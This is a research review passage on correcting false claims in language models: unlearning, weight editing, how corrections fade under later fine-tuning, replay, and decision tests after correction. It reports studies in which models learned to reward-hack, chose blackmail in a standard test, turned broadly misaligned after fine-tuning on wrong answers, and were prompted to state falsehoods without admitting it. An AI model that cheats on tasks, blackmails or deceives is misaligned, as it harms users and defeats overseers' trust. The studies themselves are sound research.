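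Document training did shape later learning in another experiment. Jose and Stastny trained the same base model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions used this kind of reasoning more often. Without the documents, learning to cheat had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, and that a model's answers may not reveal the difference.

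If they are right, correcting an established myth is the harder kind of task. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents about vaccine safety, and the model then rejects the myth that vaccines cause autism in every test. Later the developer trains it on conversations with a clinic that delays some vaccinations for practical reasons. If the old association is still there, the model might learn to be wary of vaccines in general. Testers could look for this effect, but the usual questions about autism would not reveal it.

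The evidence for this distinction is limited, though. It comes from one model and one set of programming problems, and the two sets of documents differed in subject as well as in whether an association already existed. Approval of reward hacking is also a judgement about conduct, not a fact, and the training data may give a model good grounds to associate cheating with other misconduct. The documents contradicted a largely sensible inference, whereas a correction to the vaccine myth would contradict a bad one.

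Two hundred million tokens is also tiny compared with a pretraining dataset, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. More documents, or documents about the specific ways of cheating, might have worked. But the experiment does show that a model can be trained on ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used per claim, and do well on their kinds of test, without the intended effect on later training.

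### Removing a claim without replacing it

Sometimes a developer has no true statement to put in place of a false one. When a journal retracts a paper because its data were unreliable, the right answer to the paper's question may be unknown. Unlearning would remove the paper's claim and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

The usual approach needs a forget set F, which contains questions and the answers to be removed, and a retain set R, which contains answers to be preserved. Training then minimises

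E_F[log p(a | q; θ)] + λ E_R[−log p(a | q; θ)]

where E stands for an average over the set, q is a question, a is its answer and θ the weights. Lowering the left-hand term makes the unwanted answers less probable, and lowering the right-hand one keeps the others probable. The number λ sets the balance between them. Without the retain set, training could satisfy the objective by ruining the model.

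In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. One of their datasets covers 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma. They wrote several questions about each claim, split them into two sets, applied unlearning to one set, and tested the model on both. A model that had lost the claim should fail on both sets.

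The models were OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference uses essentially the objective above. The preference method lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to a frozen copy of the original model, and its effect weakens as those answers become unlikely. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers and scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

| Model, method and question set | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | MMLU |
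|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, set 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, set 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Llama, gradient difference, set 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, preference method, set 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

After unlearning with set 1, OLMo could no longer answer about half of the questions in that set that it had previously answered, but it still answered most other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress specific questions and answers, not the claims behind them.

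In the run with set 2, however, the share of exact answers to the other questions also fell, by 33 percentage points. A more forgiving score, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the right one, fell only from 94.7 to 82.5, so the model may have changed how it phrased some answers without losing the information.

Llama with the preference method did fail on both sets, but its general knowledge suffered badly. Its 12.8 per cent on the other questions is also suspiciously low. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, including true-or-false, so a model that knew nothing should have done better by guessing. The training may have taught it to avoid the right answer, or to reply in a form that the scoring didn't accept, rather than to forget.

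Even perfect unlearning would not enable a model to reject a known falsehood. A model that has unlearned a retracted paper's findings can't warn users about them, and it could accept them again if a user or search result repeats them.

Unlearning the vaccine myth might even remove part of the correction. A forget set built around the myth would make "autism" less probable in answers about the MMR vaccine, but a good refutation needs that word too. A developer could protect refutations by including them in the retain set, which amounts to training the model on corrections.

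## Whether corrections survive further training

A correction's durability is how much of its effect remains after someone trains the model again. Suppose that a model rejects the MMR myth 40 per cent of the time before a correction, 90 per cent right after it, and 60 per cent after another round of training. The correction added 50 percentage points, of which 20 remain:

(60 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.4

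Only 40 per cent of the gain remains, even though the model still rejects the myth two-thirds as often as it did at its best.

A correction can be lost in three ways: the model is fine-tuned on unrelated material, for example to improve its coding; later training data repeats the myth; or the developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch. Most research examines unrelated fine-tuning, and nearly all of it implants false or invented facts and measures how they fade.

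### Why unrelated training can undo a correction

Facts share a model's weights, so a change that teaches the model one fact also affects others. Palit, Draye and colleagues worked out the effect for a simplified network in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). In this network, all questions have a common component of strength α. Let h be the internal state for an old fact and δ̄ the average error gradient of the new facts. Early in training, to a close approximation,

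dh/dt = −α δ̄

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so the model's answers to the old questions all shift together, in whatever direction helps it learn the new facts. If the new answers resemble one another, the old answers shift towards them too. By this reasoning, fine-tuning on thousands of health questions with the answer "yes" could change a model's answer from "no" to "yes" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, even if none of the training questions mentioned vaccines.

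Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on documents about invented people. Its recall of facts it already knew collapsed, recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, so the model still stored those facts but had lost access to them. The slow decline came instead from small changes to individual facts that added up.

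A correction is also easier to undo if the model only slightly prefers the true answer. If a corrected model gives "no" a 55 per cent probability and "yes" 45 per cent, an update that multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.65 makes "yes" the likelier answer, at 57 per cent. A model that started at 95 per cent "no" would still give "no" 92 per cent after the same update.

Finally, a model may see a well-covered correction thousands of times during pretraining, but a fine-tuned correction appears in one small dataset and won't be repeated in a later round of training on computer code. Pretrained knowledge can be forgotten too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes some of the errors that models make after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to forgetting facts they knew well.

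### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in four models, fine-tuned the models on other questions, and tested the edits again. The models were GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small and old by current standards. The researchers made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or MEND, which uses a small trained network to compute the weight changes, and compared 254 configurations in total.

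Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. The low-rank methods LoRA and DoRA train far fewer numbers, which define a compact change to the weights. On average, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of edits by 38 per cent of its original value, compared with 29 to 30 per cent for the low-rank methods. But the averages for each model tell a different story:

| Model | Reduction after low-rank fine-tuning | Reduction after full fine-tuning |
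|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 19–24% | 5% |
| GPT2-XL | 42–45% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20–26% | 74% |

Full fine-tuning did more damage only on Llama 2, so a developer can't assume that a low-rank method will protect earlier corrections.

AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.3 to 58.0 per cent and MEMIT's from 86.0 to 76.3 per cent. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because AlphaEdit stores edits where they hardly affect the model's other knowledge. That is the method's main strength, but it may also let fine-tuning overwrite the edits without worsening performance on the new task. With 10,000 edits, MEMIT's success rate did not fall, but it was only 48.6 per cent before fine-tuning. AlphaEdit's fell from 84.3 to 46.0 per cent, leaving the two methods nearly level.

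In a few cases, edits worked better after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL from 77.9 to 81.2 per cent, probably because the edits had been interfering with one another. One edit was meant to make a model give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning it answered "English", perhaps because the training had weakened a competing edit. A developer who installs thousands of corrections at once could see the same interference.

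The kind of fine-tuning data may also matter. In five of six comparisons, edits did worse after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge, than after training on commonsense questions.

The LoRA and DoRA columns appear to be swapped in one published table, and one row of Llama 2 results appears under two different test sets, so the exact figures need some caution. The large losses on Llama 2 are too consistent for such errors to explain, but small differences between methods may not be real.

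### Edited facts compared with pretrained facts

Pretrained facts could fade as fast as edited ones, so a fading edit doesn't by itself show that pretraining is better. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, directly compared how well the two kinds of facts last. They chose facts that a model already knew with some confidence, changed 50 of them to false answers, such as Apple being the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and left another 100 unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model on other material, after removing any text that shared important words with the test facts.

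These are the results for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on questions and answers:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of a single layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Meng and colleagues used ROME, a rank-one update to a model's weights, to change the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris. MALMEN and MEND both use a trained network to compute the weight change.

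Every edit had worked before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning erased more than 60 per cent of ROME's edits. The pretrained facts survived fine-tuning even better than the table shows, because editing had already reduced their retention from 100 to about 80 per cent, and fine-tuning hardly reduced it further. MALMEN's edits ended up level with the pretrained facts, but fine-tuning erased almost a fifth of them.

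The older GPT-2 XL gave similar results overall, but the ranking of the methods depended on the later training. ROME's edits survived best when that training used short factual statements in the same format as the edits, and worst when it used ordinary web text, film reviews or instructions. A correction might therefore survive one round of fine-tuning but not the next, even if neither round mentions the claim.

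A small margin can't explain these losses. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the false answers above 99 per cent. The pretrained answers started at only about 60 per cent but lasted better. The false answer "Apple" fell from 99.2 per cent to 29.7 per cent within half a pass through the training data, and to 4.9 per cent soon after the first full pass. High confidence straight after a correction is therefore poor evidence that the correction will last.

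Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because the model learned them from many different texts and stores them across many layers, whereas ROME changes a single layer. In line with this, edits to GPT-2 XL lasted about as well as pretrained facts when fine-tuning changed only the layers after the 40th of 48. But Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the layers without edits in Llama 2 removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. Freezing layers therefore does not reliably protect a correction.

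These results favour pretraining coverage over editing, at least when the edit is made with ROME. True corrections may last longer than these implanted falsehoods, but models learn popular myths in pretraining, so a myth may outlast the edit meant to correct it.

The myth may not return when the edit fades. As the edited answer "Apple" became less likely, GPT-2 XL switched to "Intel" rather than the original "Microsoft". A faded correction to a date or name may therefore leave the model with a new error. But a question such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism has few possible answers, so a model that stops answering "no" is more likely to return to the myth.

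### Facts learned from documents

Document training may last better than weight editing, since it produces a firmer belief to begin with. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that mentioned invented companies and other invented things, then on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. The finished model still assigned a probability of about 94 per cent to the invented things being real, compared with 53 per cent for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Commercial post-training is much longer, however.

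The documents also promoted concern for animal welfare, but this only weakly affected the finished model's behaviour. The model scored 46 out of 100, compared with 29 without the documents and 66 when the researchers trained on the documents last. Later training can therefore leave a belief in place while weakening its influence on behaviour.

The effect of an intervention before post-training can also fade almost completely. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents about good values. Before post-training, it never used blackmail in a standard test, while a comparison model did so 19 per cent of the time. After the first stage of post-training, the rates were 31.5 and 37 per cent. The documents taught values rather than facts, but Graf and colleagues saw a similar decline when they fine-tuned models with a planted commercial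 preference. Corrective text in pretraining may need to be plentiful as well as early for its effect to last.

### One correction after another

Training a model on a new correction can make it forget earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training data for each fact either repeated the same statement in two formats or contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. After the twentieth fact, the model answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly with repeated statements and 46 per cent with varied examples.

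It would be natural to conclude that varied examples make a fact more durable. A further experiment showed otherwise. The researchers taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the two kinds of training separately:

| Training for the first fact | Correct answers about it after ten repeated statements | Correct answers about it after ten varied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
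| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended heavily on how it learned the later ones, with no clear effect from how it learned the first. Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may partly explain this. If corrections behave the same way, training a correction carefully cannot protect it from careless training later, which other people can do once a developer publishes the model's weights.

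Forgotten facts often left traces in the model. When the model could no longer use a fact to answer any test question, a statement of that fact still kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained from training. About 69 per cent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. These results fit Palit and colleagues' account of new facts hiding older knowledge, and Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can verify facts they can no longer state. This does not help a user who gets the wrong answer, but a developer might be able to restore such a correction with little further training.

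O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that reduced the overlap between successive low-rank updates, but the share of correct answers on the harder questions rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent.

Weight editing has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) shows that 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B work much better when computed together than one after another. In *HiEdit* (2026), several existing methods were used to make 5,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, and by the end the first 500 had deteriorated significantly.

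Newer methods handle long sequences of edits much better. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) introduces a method that remains effective through 2 million edits, while some older methods drop to almost zero in much shorter sequences. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory inside the model and maintains high success through 5,000 of them. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through stories and reasoning questions, and performance on earlier batches declined only modestly over five rounds. Long sequences of corrections are therefore feasible, but these tests follow edits with more edits, not with ordinary fine-tuning. AlphaEdit's losses on Llama 2 show that a method designed to protect existing knowledge may not protect its own edits from ordinary fine-tuning.

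### Replaying old material

The most common remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old material into new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the objective as

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where λ sets the weight given to the old material. In their best version, L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved from what they were before the new training. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models of up to about a billion parameters.

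The model can generate the old text itself, so replay doesn't require the original data. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 1B with only the marker that begins a document, then replayed the text it generated while teaching it a hardware design language. Its average score on three tests of general knowledge and science hardly fell. But replay has limits in models with no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not learn more Spanish without losing some of its English.

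Replaying earlier training data does not guarantee that a particular correction will survive. If a model generates the replay text freely, it might produce a million pages without mentioning an erratum to an EU directive. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* that coverage matters even when the amount of replay stays the same. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, then on biographies of new people. Replaying one biography of every earlier person preserved more knowledge than replaying two biographies of half of them. Replay helped even when it made up only 10 per cent of the training data.

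The researchers also tested replay text that the old model wrote itself. When they prompted it with random excerpts from the new biographies, a 160-million-parameter model later got 19 per cent of the old facts right, judged by the first token of each answer. When they chose the most informative excerpts instead, it got 56 per cent right. The model learned the new facts about equally well in both cases.

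A developer can keep the training examples for corrections and replay some of them in every later round. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests this on a sequence of six sets of facts. When half of each round's material came from earlier sets, the model kept 84.8 per cent of its recall of the first set after five more rounds, compared with 19.3 per cent without replay. But across all six sets, it recalled only 31.0 per cent of the facts, about half the 61.2 per cent it recalled when it learned them all together.

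Developers already use replay, usually to preserve broad skills. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mix of its original training data and text the model had generated. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adds old material only when the model's loss on a replay collection rises, so a fading correction would go unnoticed unless the collection included it. Replay also preserves any myths in the old material.

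### Training on the falsehood again

Fine-tuning on unrelated data is the least likely to undo a correction, because none of that data supports the myth. A developer who updates a model with new web pages will usually include some that support it. None of the experiments above corrected a falsehood and then trained the model on it again, so the evidence on whether a correction would survive such an update is indirect.

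In Wang and colleagues' theory, a model trained for long enough on a new collection without replaying earlier data eventually gives answers that depend only on the new collection. Penalising changes to important weights only slows this down, whereas replay changes the model's final answers. If 90 per cent of the later passages on vaccines and autism support the myth and the other 10 per cent are replayed corrections, the model would eventually reject the myth about 10 per cent of the time in similar contexts, however often it rejected it before. The theory describes a single-layer network, and real updates usually stop long before this point.

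Pretraining coverage wouldn't fully protect a model either, since false texts overrode even common facts in Churina and colleagues' models. It is still unclear whether a correction learned in pretraining would last longer than one learned in fine-tuning. To find out, researchers could take two models that reject a myth equally often, one because of pretraining and the other because of later training, and train both on the same pages promoting the myth.

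### Moving to a new model

A successor trained from scratch doesn't use the old model's weights, so a correction stored only in those weights is lost. The developer has to compute a weight edit again for the new model, because the edit is a list of changes to particular numbers in the old one. Developers who trained on pairs of claims and refutations or on synthetic documents can reuse that data if they kept it, but they have to repeat the training.

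There is a shortcut between versions of the same model. Nutter and colleagues trained on synthetic documents before post-training, recorded the resulting change in the weights, Δ, and added it to the finished model:

θ_corrected = θ_finished + Δ

With five false claims in Qwen3-14B, this "grafting" produced a belief score of 82 out of 100, compared with 93 for training the finished model directly, and did far less damage to the model's other abilities. In OLMo 3 32B, a single Δ worked on every later version tested. A developer could therefore store a correction as a Δ and add it again after each round of post-training. This works because the versions descend from the same weights, whereas a model that started from different random weights has no matching weights to add Δ to.

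A developer can reuse a document index with a new model without any training, but should check that the model still searches when it needs to and follows what it finds. Published corrections can also reach the new model through its pretraining data. For example, a model with a cutoff after August 2026 could learn from McDonald's fact-check and any articles that repeat it. Fine-tuning or retrieval would then only have to cover the gap between two generations of models. If the publisher blocks crawlers or the developer's filters discard the page, someone has to correct each new model again.

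## What a correction leaves unrepaired

A correction can survive later training and still fix only the model's answer when someone asks about the claim. A full repair would also make the model's plans, summaries and decisions what they would have been if it had never learned the falsehood. Researchers who test belief depth check whether an implanted claim affects outputs like these, but few have checked whether a falsehood still does after a correction.

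### Corrected claims in human memory

Psychologists have studied a similar gap in people for decades. In the continued influence effect, a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have read its retraction. In a typical experiment, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, in which an early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids and a later one withdraws this explanation. When asked what could have caused the explosions, participants often still mention the liquids. A correction usually reduces reliance on the falsehood, but often not to the level of people who never read the falsehood, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect also occurs in people who demonstrably remember the correction,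 so forgetting can't fully explain it.

*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible reasons why misinformation can keep influencing readers after a correction. Readers may fail to combine the correction with the story they have already formed, or they may store both versions and recall the more familiar one first. The effect was small but reliable in *You don't have to tell a story!*, and *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a retracted claim about a person may keep its influence only if it fits the other information about them.

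None of this explains what training does to a model's weights, and one finding may even be reversed in language models. Wong and colleagues review evidence that a correction works better on people when it repeats the claim it rejects, probably because readers then notice the conflict. But repeating the claim also trains a language model to predict it. The design of the experiments is more useful here, because they compare people who read a falsehood and its correction with people who never read the falsehood.

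### A game that depends on a fact

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) made the same kind of comparison with language models in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained one copy of a model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and another on true statements in the same positions. They then tested both copies directly and in a game called Guess the Capital, which never appeared in the training data.

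The game uses a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A fixed rule picks a card based on the model's answers to seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. The model never sees the whole board and isn't told that a decision depends on its answers. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the answers change.

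Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The rule picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so one wrong answer never changes the result. The following invented board follows the game's rules and shows three of the eight cards.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers if the capital is Paris | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
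| Answers if it is Berlin | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Answers if it is Madrid | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| The model's answers | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The model answers the second and third questions as if the capital were Berlin, and gets the seventh wrong for an unrelated reason. Its answers now differ from the Madrid pattern in one place, from the Paris and Berlin patterns in three places each, and from the other five patterns in at least three. The rule therefore picks Madrid as the closest match, although no training document linked Madrid to France. A falsehood can thus cause a wrong decision that looks unrelated to it.

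Tian and Rizoiu first measured the effect of the false statements alone, in eight models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the answers of copies trained on true statements. The share of correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points.

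Even when a model passed the direct test, the false statements could still affect its decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. In these cases, its average preference for the true capital had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. The direct test records only which answer the model prefers, so it missed almost the entire change.

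### Right answers and wrong decisions after correction

In the main correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three runs, each with a different set of 11 countries. They first trained the model on data in which they had replaced every true statement about these countries' capitals with a false one, then trained it for 2,048 more steps on the true statements. They gave the same correction to a clean model, which had seen only true statements.

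The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons, so they would have passed an ordinary factual test. In the game, they reached the right card only 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for picking at random. The clean models scored 88.4 per cent after the same correction.

The corrected models' errors differ from the continued influence effect, though the two look similar. People in the warehouse experiments keep drawing on the retracted cause, but the corrected models' answers led to the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards (3 per cent), much less often than random picking would. On 696 boards, the model picked wrongly even though it preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct test.

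On the seven questions, the models had become almost as likely to answer "true" when that was wrong (49.0 per cent of the time) as when it was correct (50.1 per cent). They did badly even on questions where the true and false capitals led to the same answer, getting 39.1 per cent right, compared with 86.1 per cent for the clean models.

The misinformed models still made mostly correct decisions before the correction, scoring 81.1 to 93.5 per cent. The corrective training reduced their scores to between 6.5 and 17.1 per cent.

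To separate the effect of the corrective text from that of extra training, Tian and Rizoiu also gave both kinds of model an equal amount of training on text that left out the countries concerned. Let P be the game score of a misinformed model and A that of a clean one. The extra cost of correction to a misinformed model is then

Δ = (P after correction − P after other text) − (A after correction − A after other text)

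In the three runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. The published ranges imply that the misinformed model in the second run scored at most about 62 per cent after the other text, so additional training of any kind seems to have caused some of the damage there.

The cause is unknown, but the choice of false capitals may have contributed. Each was the true capital of another country in the set, so the model had to learn 11 wrong pairings and then reverse them, using the same names throughout. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* links this kind of overlap between names to forgetting. Training a model on facts about invented places with realistic names made it forget facts about real places, while training on even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. If overlap was the problem, correcting a single myth should be much safer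 than correcting several related facts.

Three runs of one small model are little evidence for a general rule. Tian and Rizoiu began with nine combinations of a model and a type of fact, and dropped six because the clean models couldn't play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, some clean models also fell below the required score after further training, so the researchers couldn't attribute failures there to the earlier misinformation. The training was also unusually repetitive. The result shows that a model can give a correct answer and still make useless decisions, but not how often this would happen with a developer's more varied data.

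### When the truth was there all along

Decisions degraded much less when Tian and Rizoiu added falsehoods to the training data without removing the truth. They trained the same model on 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones about each capital. This mix is closer to what a model is trained on for a popular myth, because pretraining data usually contains some corrective text too.

After the correction, the misinformed and clean models both preferred the true capital in 98.8 per cent of comparisons. In the game, the misinformed models dropped from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. They did better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others. Pretraining coverage may therefore make a later correction less disruptive, even when it isn't enough to make the model reject the falsehood. But the comparison is rough, because the two experiments differed in other ways and half of the clean models'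 scores after further training were below 80 per cent.

The correction did not completely remove the falsehood. The corrected models' median preference for the true capital was between 4.50 and 5.13 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 12.94 to 16.81 for the clean models. When instructed to use the false capital, the corrected models gave answers that led to it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models. A user who insists on a myth might likewise find it easier to sway a model that once learned it, although here the models were instructed to play along, not given an argument for the false capital.

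Leaving the falsehood out of further training didn't remove it. After Tian and Rizoiu trained the misinformed models for another 2,048 steps on geography statements about other countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. A developer who discovers a myth in the training data therefore can't expect it to fade with further training on data that omits it.

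Training on true statements removed the false answers in single runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and they did not return during another 512,000 tokens of training on other subjects. But both models then failed many of the decision questions, as did models never trained on the falsehoods. Llama gave invalid replies to all 768 questions.

Adding the fact to the prompt may help where training falls short. In a pilot with one corrected model, including the true capital in the prompt raised the number of correct picks from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. This model came from the experiment where most decisions had held up, so the pilot doesn't show whether a prompt could help the models that scored near chance.

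### A false story without its number

A false claim often has several parts, and a correction or a test may cover only one of them. Tian and Rizoiu studied this with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, in which users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and had charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately.

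The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The posts made up less than 2 per cent of the training tokens. The models then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, in three runs for each kind of text. Most of the requests didn't mention arson.

The models trained on the misleading posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the neutral text. Seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, and the others gave different numbers, such as 13 in one briefing. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the false accounts.

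Another experiment varied the number and the wording separately:

| Training text | Answers mentioning arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people, charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the pattern is clear. A model would still learn the arson story from a correction that corrected 183 to 24 but kept the words "arrested for arson".

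Decisions based on the false figure of 183 also didn't recover as the models repeated it less often. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and 100. The true figure exceeds neither. Between an early point in training and the end, the models trained on the false posts went from answering 183 in 22 of 48 replies to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which still exceeds both thresholds. The false posts were not the only cause, because the models trained on neutral text ended with 68 wrong results, and even those trained on the corrected posts had 48.

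These models learned either the false version or the corrected one, never both in sequence, so the experiment doesn't show how well a later correction works. It does show what to test after a correction. For the MMR claim, a tester should check whether the model suggests any link with autism, as well as whether it repeats the details of Wakefield's 12 children.

### Training a model to state what it disbelieves

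Even when a model gives the new answer every time, its internal states may still favour the old one. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that this mismatch is associated with worse behaviour on unrelated subjects. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in one narrow area spreads to others, as it did in Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

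Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that were harmless in themselves. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned the model on each level separately. When they tested the model on unrelated questions, 4 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and over 60 per cent were after training on the worst.

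Their second experiment is closer to a correction because it changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already held firmly, such as Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, and trained separate copies of the model to state the opposite. They generated the training answers in two ways. In the instructed version, a prompt told the model to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never to admit that it was false. In the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so the copies trained only on ordinary-looking questions and answers.

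All the copies learned to state the false claim. To see how much of the original belief was left, the researchers scored true and false statements with a probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores for unrelated text. A high value means that the truth still outranks the claim the model now makes.

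Copies that kept more of their belief in the truth gave more misaligned answers. For the instructed version, the correlation was 0.77 on one set of test questions and 0.96 on another, though the 0.96 apparently leaves out a fact about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern. The immersive version produced less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Copies trained on the true facts behaved no worse than the original model.

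Disbelief may not cause the misbehaviour, though. A model told to deceive wrote the instructed answers, which may carry traces of that instruction even without the prompt. The two versions also led to different amounts of misalignment at the same level of surviving belief, so something else must matter too. Wang and colleagues' results don't fully fit the disbelief explanation either, since subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. That difference might come from the scoring, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them.

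### Whether true corrections carry the same risk

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the misaligned copies on falsehoods, whereas a correction trains a model on the truth. They argue that training on the truth may not help, because if an update contradicts what a model has learned, the model processes it as a false claim even when it is true. Their experiment didn't test this, because the true facts they used as a control agreed with what the model had already learned. Most of the correct advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments probably also agreed with what their models had learned.

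The risk looks small for the MMR myth. A model trained on data like Dolma, where corrections of the myth outnumber repetitions, has probably learned the correction already, and training on more corrections would only reinforce it. Training on an obscure erratum should also be fairly safe, because a model is unlikely to have firmly learned any figure for how long an EU directive requires employers to keep records.

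An error is most worrying when the model learned it thoroughly and the pretraining data hardly ever contradicts it, as with medical guidance that stood for decades and changed after the training cutoff. In such cases, fine-tuning on the correction is most likely to make the model say something that its internal states represent as false. Researchers could test this by choosing new guidance that a model confidently rejects. They would fine-tune one copy on bare answers and another on a full account of what changed and why, then check both for misbehaviour on other subjects.

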